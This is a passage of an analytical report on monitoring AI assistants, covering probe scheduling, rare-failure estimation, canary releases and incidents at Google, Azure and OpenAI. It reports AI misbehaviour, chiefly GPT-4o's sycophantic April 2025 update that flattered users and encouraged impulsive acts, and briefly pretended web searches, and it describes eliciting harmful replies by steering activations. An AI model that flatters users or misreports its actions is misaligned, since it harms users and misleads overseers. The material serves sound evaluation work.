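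These are upper limits, though people sometimes mistake them for estimates. When a side effect never appeared in trials and patients reported it only after the drug went on sale, drug regulators use 3/n to classify how common it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

The same arithmetic gives the number of probes needed to see a rare failure. Calculator hacking, the pretended web searches in OpenAI's study, occurred 35 times in 100,000 replies. A set of 200 probes has a 7% chance of including at least one case, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 8,560 independent probes. Estimating the rate with a typical error of about 20% of its value requires 25 failures, which would take around 71,000 probes.

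### Sending the same 200 prompts all day

At 200 an hour, the company sends 8,560 probes in under two days, but they are not independent if it repeats the same 200 prompts every hour. Whether this matters depends on the fault. Suppose one fault spoils one reply in 1,000 at random, whatever the prompt, and another spoils every reply to one prompt in 1,000. Users would see the same failure rate from both.

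| Chance of seeing the fault at least once in a day | Same 200 prompts every hour | 200 new prompts every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Random fault | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Fault tied to certain prompts | 18.1% | 99.2% |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test score into two parts. Prediction variance arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data variance arises because some questions are harder than others. Repeating a question reduces only the prediction variance.

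Suppose 1% of replies fail, and half of the variance comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between replies to the same prompt. The 4,800 replies that 200 prompts produce in a day then estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 384 independent replies would. However many times the company repeated those 200 prompts, the estimate would never be more precise than one from 400 independent replies.

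Repetition is much more useful for comparing two versions of the assistant, because both can answer the same questions. Wang calculates that on a programming test with 164 questions, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if each model answers each question once and the comparison ignores that the questions were the same. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging many answers to each, lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

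### Fixed times and random times

Probes sent at the same moment also share conditions, such as how busy the servers are. Suppose a fault breaks the whole service once, for ten minutes, at an unpredictable time. If all 200 prompts go out together every hour, on the hour, they have a 10/60, or 16.7%, chance of catching it. If the batch goes out at random times, once an hour on average, the chance is 1 − e^(−1/6), or 15.4%. Random timing does slightly worse because two batches sometimes fall within the same ten minutes, which leaves more gaps elsewhere.

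The company can do much better by spreading the prompts through the hour. With one every 18 seconds, about 33 fall within any ten minutes, and five failures are enough to set off the alarm. But mild faults become harder to notice. If the fault makes an extra 5% of requests fail, those 33 prompts produce one or two extra failures, while a whole batch sent during the fault would produce about ten.

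Some probes, such as one that resumes a long session, are too slow or expensive to send every few seconds. Sending them on a fixed schedule is risky if a fault recurs. Suppose a clean-up job breaks the service from 15 to 25 minutes past every hour. A probe sent every hour, on the hour, never catches it. Probes sent at random times, at the same average rate, have a 98% chance of catching it within a day. If the job ran on the hour instead, every fixed probe would fail, and the service would seem permanently down.

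*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998), a memo on measuring the internet also known as RFC 2330, recommends sending probes at random times, partly for this reason. It adds that someone who can predict the probes can make the network behave well just when they arrive, and that regular probes can make the network itself behave periodically. It generally recommends Poisson sampling, in which a probe is equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one was sent.

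The mathematical argument for Poisson sampling is a theorem called PASTA ("Poisson arrivals see time averages"). If a service is down for a sixth of the time, about a sixth of Poisson probes will arrive while it is down, and the match gets closer with more probes. The theorem requires that the system's past doesn't influence when later probes are sent.

A simple script can easily break that condition. Suppose it waits for each reply and then pauses for a minute on average. Replies normally take a second, but the service is down for four hours a day, and during that time the script gives up on each probe after five minutes. It sends about 1,180 probes in the 20 hours when the service is up and 40 in the four hours when it is down. Only 3.3% of the probes fail, although the service is down 16.7% of the time. Paxson's most accurate procedure avoids this by choosing random probe times in advance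 and keeping to them, even if two probes overlap.

### When other schedules do better

In *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement* (2006), Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues argue that engineers rely too much on the theorem. It guarantees the right average in the long run, but not a close estimate from a limited number of probes. In their simulations of network delays, many other random schedules were also right on average, as long as the probes added almost no load. When delays came in bursts, Poisson probes gave less precise estimates than evenly spaced ones, because Poisson probes often fall close together and measure the same burst twice.

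Evenly spaced probes failed badly in one simulation because they always arrived at the same point in the other traffic's cycle. That traffic was also regular, and the gap between probes was exactly ten times the gap between its packets. Baccelli and colleagues recommend random gaps with a minimum length, for example between 0.9 and 1.1 times the average.

For an hourly probe, that means gaps of 54 to 66 minutes. Two probes can never fall within the same ten minutes, so the chance of catching the single fault goes back up to 16.7%. The probe times also drift slowly, so the probes could easily miss the clean-up job on the first day but would rarely miss it for a whole week.

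The choice between random and evenly spaced probes may not matter much on a busy network. *Poisson versus periodic path probing or does PASTA matter* compared the two schedules on internet connections between 23 machines and found insignificant differences in almost all sessions. But adding a few random minutes to a schedule takes little effort, and software companies run many jobs on the hour, which probes sent at fixed times could always hit or always miss.

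Some evidence suggests that the quality of an AI service varies with the time of day and week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours for nearly three months. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, and regular rhythms moved it by 0.139 from lowest to highest. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the ten-reply averages to these rhythms, although the six they list seem large enough to explain only about half of that. They suggest that the provider may save computation when its servers are busy, but they could not observe this.

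*Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 replied faster at the weekend but that its results were fairly stable over five days. That test was too short to rule out small periodic changes. Tschisgale and Wulff's result comes from one problem and one model, but it is still a good reason to run probes at different times of day.

Even an exact average of the failure rate over time can differ from the rate users experience, because users don't arrive evenly. Suppose half of a day's requests come in the four busiest hours, when 5% fail, and 1% fail during the rest of the day. The average over time is 1.7%, but 3% of users' requests fail. The company can correct for this by weighting each probe by how busy the service was at the time.

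### Failures too rare to wait for

A failure that happens once in a million replies would take about three million independent probes to find with 95% confidence. One alternative is to oversample risky requests and weight the results to correct for it, as with a changed traffic mix.

Suppose 1% of users' requests are about medicines, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 3% of its replies to those and in 5 of every 100,000 other replies. The overall failure rate is about 35 in 100,000. With 10,000 random probes, the company would expect three or four failures, so its estimate could easily be half or double the true rate. If it makes 5,000 of the probes about medicines, it can expect about 150 failures from those. Each of those counts as 0.02 of a failure in the estimate, because medicines make up 50% of the probes but 1% of the traffic. Together they add about 30 per 100,000 to the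 estimated rate, with a typical error of two or three per 100,000.

The other 5,000 probes will probably all pass. By the rule of three, the failure rate for other requests could still be as high as 60 in 100,000, which is more than the overall rate the company is trying to measure. If one of these probes fails, it counts almost double and adds 20 per 100,000 to the estimate. Oversampling therefore gives a precise estimate of the risk the company already suspects but a poor estimate of other risks.

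*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the replies to a single prompt. The method steers the model's activations to make a less safe version, collects replies from that version, and uses a judge model to mark the harmful ones. Each harmful reply's weight is the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the less safe version would. For example, if 200 of 500 replies are harmful and their average weight is 1/4,000, the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 200/(4,000 × 500), or one in 10,000.

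These estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method works only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. If it rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low. The researchers also needed access to the model's internals, and their judge can make mistakes. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary replies can't confirm.

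A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question in 25 ways without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer, compared with 19% for the riskiest rewording.

Estimating rare failures across many different inputs is harder still. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token, at rates between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models, for which earlier researchers had measured the true rates by running more than four billion inputs. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the token often found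 none and estimated zero. A method that worked from the model's activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer on average, but its estimates varied more. An estimate of zero is not proof of safety, and an operator who mainly fears missing a danger might reasonably prefer the overestimates.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

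In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict the worst case in a much larger number of requests. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p of a bad reply and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot the ten highest scores against how rarely prompts score that high. Extreme value theory predicts that, in many situations, these points will lie close to a straight line, so they extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

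Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a one in a million chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

The researchers tested this mostly on prompts asking Claude models how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The remaining 28% must therefore have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted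 a curve to all the scores.

The line depends on only the ten highest-scoring prompts, so a different test set can give a quite different forecast. The method also assumes that the test prompts and later requests come from the same source, and the researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. The method may miss a fault that occurs only with something absent from the test, such as a file format that appears in one request in 50,000, because those ten scores would not reflect it.

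The two methods can work together. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling enough replies to every prompt would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues' weighting reduces the computation needed to estimate the chance of any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most questions probably had versions in both groups, which makes this a fairly easy test.

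### The cost of false alarms

More frequent probes catch more faults, but they also set off more false alarms. Suppose each of the company's 200 prompts fails 1% of the time at random. An alarm that goes off at five failures would then do so by chance in about 5.2% of hours. If the company runs the same check separately in ten countries, it would get about 12 false alarms a day. In one country with one real fault a week, about nine in ten alarms would be false even if the check caught every fault, so engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

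The company could require eight failures instead of five, which would reduce false alarms to fewer than one a month. But if a fault raised the failure rate to 3%, the chance of noticing it in a given hour would fall from about 70% to about 25%. It may be better to send all 200 prompts again whenever five or more fail, and call an engineer only if five or more fail the second time. That gives about two false alarms a month and still catches the 3% fault about half the time in any hour. It would miss a fault that ended before the second run.

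Too few false alarms can also be a warning. Paxson points out that if a statistical test that should wrongly reject 5% of genuine samples rejects far fewer, someone may have doctored the data. If prompts failed at random 1% of the time, the company's alarm should have gone off about 37 times in the month it stayed silent. The true failure rate may simply be lower, since at 0.5% the company would expect only two or three alarms. But the alarm would also stay silent if the same two prompts failed every hour and the other 198 always passed, or if a cache were returning yesterday's answers.

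## What does a release to a few real users show that probes do not?

The company has to choose which requests to send as probes, however carefully it schedules them. In a canary release, the requests come from users, but nobody has written down the right answers to them. The company therefore has to judge the new version by comparing the users who get it with those who still have the old one.

### How operators compare the two versions

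Google gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If a canary release sends it 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 5% × 20%, or 1%. For a service that is allowed to fail 0.1% of its requests in a month, an hour of this canary release uses up 1.4% of the month's allowance, compared with 28% for an hour of a full release.

An overall error rate of 1% is also easy to mistake for ordinary noise, so the operator has to count errors separately for each version. The separate counts show a rate of 20% for the new version and near zero for the old one. If the difference is too large, the operator goes back to the old version. Otherwise, the operator gives the new one to more users.

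Google recommends comparing at most a dozen measures that reflect problems users would notice. Errors and response times work well, but processor use is less useful because it can rise without harming anyone. A burst of "page not found" errors may mean that the new version has lost a page, or that someone has posted a wrong link on a popular forum. Google suggests leaving these errors out of the comparison and using a probe to check that the page still loads.

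The old and new versions should run at the same time. Suppose the assistant fails 3% of requests at weekends and 2% on weekdays, and a new version raises those rates to 3.75% and 2.5%. If the company switches everyone over on Monday morning, the failure rate falls from 3% to 2.5%, so the new version looks like an improvement even though it fails more often.

Even two versions running side by side can differ for reasons unrelated to the change. A server that has just started has an empty cache and may be slow at first. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, therefore advise starting some fresh servers with the old version at the same time as the new version and comparing the two. They also suggest running the comparison with the same version on both sides, because any difference it reports would mean the comparison is faulty.

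### When real users give an unrepresentative test

A small service may not have enough traffic to detect a small change in its failure rate this way. Suppose 3% of replies fail under the old version and 4% under the new. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2,800 requests in the canary group, which gets the new version. A service that receives ten requests an hour and sends 5% of them to the new version would take almost eight months to collect that many.

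A company testing a chat assistant should assign each account to one version. Otherwise, as Google points out, one version's response can change the user's next request, which may then go to the other version and muddle the comparison. Assigning whole accounts further increases the number of requests needed, because requests from one person tend to succeed or fail together. If each user sends 20 requests and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is 0.1, the company needs about 8,000 requests instead of 2,800.

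A canary release at three in the morning may miss performance faults, because they usually appear under heavy load. Some load faults don't appear at any hour when the canary gets only a small share of the traffic. If the new version sends twice as many queries to a shared database, giving it 5% of the traffic adds only 5% to the database's work, while a full release doubles that work.

The machines running the new version may also be unusual. If they are overloaded, the new version looks worse than it is. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, one update passed all its early stages but failed in a single French region, where it conflicted with another component. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Gandalf* that the fault reached only three customer subscriptions because the monitoring system was still running.

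Operators often release first to staff or volunteers, who are more forgiving than customers but may ask for different things. They may also use different software, as Anthropic's staff did before the 2026 faults in Claude Code.

Slow faults may not appear until after the test ends. Another Azure update made machines crash between 24 and 72 hours after installation, because the script that upgraded the network cards had skipped one hardware revision. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a review of a paper on Facebook's canary tests, similarly asks whether those tests would miss a memory leak. A company that releases every day can't watch each version for a week without running several canary releases at once, which Google strongly advises against.

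A release to a few real users can also miss a fault if none of them does what triggers it. In May 2025 Google added a feature to the system that checks customers' quotas and released it region by region without trouble. No request during the rollout used the faulty code, which ran only after a certain kind of policy change. Two weeks later someone made such a change and left some fields blank by mistake. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the new policy data spread worldwide within seconds and the quota-checking programs crashed everywhere. A test that submitted a policy with blank fields would probably have exposed the fault before release.

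The old and new versions usually share databases, caches and networks. If the new version fills a shared cache with bad replies, users of the old version get them too. Service gets worse for both groups, but the difference between them stays small, so the comparison passes. Google therefore recommends also checking each group against a fixed target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding.

### What operators have measured

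Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, according to *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018). An engineer's release tool specifies which machines have the change and which don't. Once the service has collected at least five minutes of data, it compares measures such as crash rates between the two groups and returns "pass" or "fail". A change normally fails if it fails on any one measure, but the service ignores differences that have often appeared in similar releases.

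Davidovič and Beyer write that the service has "likely prevented hundreds" of outages serious enough for a formal review, and that groups without it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may differ in other ways, though, such as having older software or fewer engineers. The team considered ignoring some failed verdicts to see what happened, but so many factors affect the size of an outage that it didn't expect a clear answer. Instead, it mostly studied large outages that the service could have prevented but didn't. Those outages show which features to add, but not how many outages the service has prevented.

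The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. The estimate is plausible, because Google says that most of its own incidents begin with a change to software or settings, and canary releases could catch many of them. But the only evidence for the estimate is one sentence by Davidovich and Chamley, who work at Waze and Google Cloud, in a post promoting a release tool that Google helped build. They don't say how many incidents Waze counted, over what period, or how it decided which ones were preventable. I wouldn't use the figure to predict what another operator would gain.

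Microsoft's monitoring system for Azure, Gandalf, caught 155 critical failures during 2018 in the software that runs on Azure's machines, and 92.4% of its alarms there were correct. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, but only in the sense that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Smaller faults, which recall would normally count, may have got through.

For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf checked more than 1,200 regional releases. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two faults, so it caught 37 of the 39 real faults, or about 95%. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, which seems to be the share of all releases in which Gandalf didn't miss a fault. That share would be high for almost any detector because most releases are harmless.

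### Correct warnings that didn't stop a release

A canary release protects users only if someone or something acts on the result. In April 2016, Google's engineers released a network configuration that mistakenly omitted all the internet addresses of its cloud computing service. The canary step correctly found the configuration unsafe, but Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016) explains that a separate bug kept this result from reaching the rollout program. As each site dropped the addresses, the network sent its traffic to the remaining sites, so most users noticed only longer delays. When the last site dropped them, the service lost its incoming traffic in every region for 18 minutes.

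The Register's *Google's crash canaries' muted chirping led to load balancer brownout* (2016) reports that a canary step gave a warning about Google's load balancers, but it was too vague for the engineer on call to halt the rollout. Later alerts stopped the rollout partway.

People also overrule clear warnings. An Azure team decided that the failures Gandalf had flagged were unrelated to its update and had the block lifted. When Gandalf blocked the update again at the next stage, the team looked harder and found that its update was at fault. Users of Google's release-checking service have also pushed out broken releases after a failed verdict. Repeatedly retrying a release there adds another risk, because the service learns from past releases and may eventually classify a dangerous difference as normal.

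### The ChatGPT update that test users liked

OpenAI's GPT-4o release of April 2025 shows a different weakness of trials with real users, which can give good results even when the new version is bad for those users.

OpenAI had combined several model changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

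Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test conversations. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their votes, preferences and usage with other users'. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that they were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response.

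The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday started to restore the previous model, which took about a day.

In terms of the earlier equation, the small trial should have had little error from the mix or from special handling, since the requests and the service were both real. The error came from the pass criterion. People often enjoy flattery, so it scored well on votes and return visits. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer trial might have helped, but not if return visits still counted as a good sign.

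A simple set of probes could have done better here than the release to real users. The company could have described some obviously bad plans to the model and checked that each reply mentioned a serious problem. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The trial compared the new version with an older one that had the same fault to some degree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the model OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. A canary release can show that a new version is no worse than the old one without showing that either is good.

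OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look favourable. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to its expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers who want to give feedback may notice more than ordinary users, but they won't be typical users.

By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The agreement between the offline and live results is useful because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which could have improved the offline result without helping users. It would be less reassuring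 if the judge that scored the real replies missed the same kinds of sycophancy as the one used in training.

### Searching real conversations for failures

Once a version has reached everyone, there is no control group, but operators can still read complaints and review conversations. User reports helped Anthropic isolate its faults in 2025 and 2026. Such reports help less when users don't know that anything is wrong. In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o release, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were closer to fan letters than complaints, but they turned out to be an early sign of trouble. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

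*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search that OpenAI has since built, which doesn't require anyone to list the possible failures in advance. A judge model searches past conversations for ones where the user's mood gets worse, then considers whether the assistant caused it. The judge explains what went wrong and scores its severity from 0 to 7, and a model groups similar cases.

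In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so a judge might well have passed the reply. The fault became obvious only when the user ran the macro and reported the lost data. Probes and single-reply replays end before that point. In another case, the assistant ended nearly every message with the same offer of further help, which was harmless at first but irritating after eight turns.

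Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Reviewing them is a good way to find violations, but a poor way to estimate how common violations are. Suppose the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. Reviewing only the conversations that worsened would then catch 18% of all violations, even if the judge made no mistakes. This method also seems badly suited to finding sycophancy, since flattered users may leave happier than they came. The company would also need to review a random sample, both to estimate the failure rate and to find faults that users like.

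Like deployment simulation, the search covers only users who let OpenAI use their data. Because it examines past conversations, it can protect only later users. Meta also uses real errors to find hardware faults, tracing application crashes back to faulty chips.

### Which method suits which fault?

| Fault | Method that suits it | Why another method may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The service breaks at night, when nobody is using it | Probes | A canary release needs users |
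| A rare setting crashes the program | Tests written for that setting | Users may not trigger it during the rollout |
| A new version fails on requests that nobody thought to test | Canary release | Probes contain only what their authors chose |
| A new version causes crashes after two days | Long canary release | Short tests end too soon |
| A shared search index goes out of date | Probes with current answers | Old and new versions fail equally |
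| The assistant flatters users | Probes with a strict pass criterion, expert testers, review of a random sample | Users' votes may reward it |
| Good-looking code destroys a user's data | Review of later messages | The reply alone may pass |

A canary release finds a fault by letting it happen to someone, which is the strongest reason to use probes first. To have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one request in 10,000, the new version must serve about 30,000 requests, and on average three of them will fail. Three failures may be acceptable for bad recipes but not for dangerous medical advice. Google suggests starting with a very small group and looking only for obvious trouble, such as crashes, then enlarging the group to measure subtler effects. This limits the harm but takes longer.

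The effect on users' privacy depends on what the operator measures. An operator can count errors and delays without anyone reading a conversation, but those counts would have looked normal for the flattering version of GPT-4o. To judge the quality of an answer, a person or a model usually has to read it, and the operator needs users' permission for that.

Delaying a release also harms users when the new version fixes a problem. In early 2018 Microsoft had to protect millions of Azure machines from two serious processor flaws, and every extra day of testing would have left customers exposed. It released the fix quickly and set Gandalf to raise an alarm on weaker evidence than usual. Microsoft had enough engineers to investigate the false alarms, but a smaller company might not.
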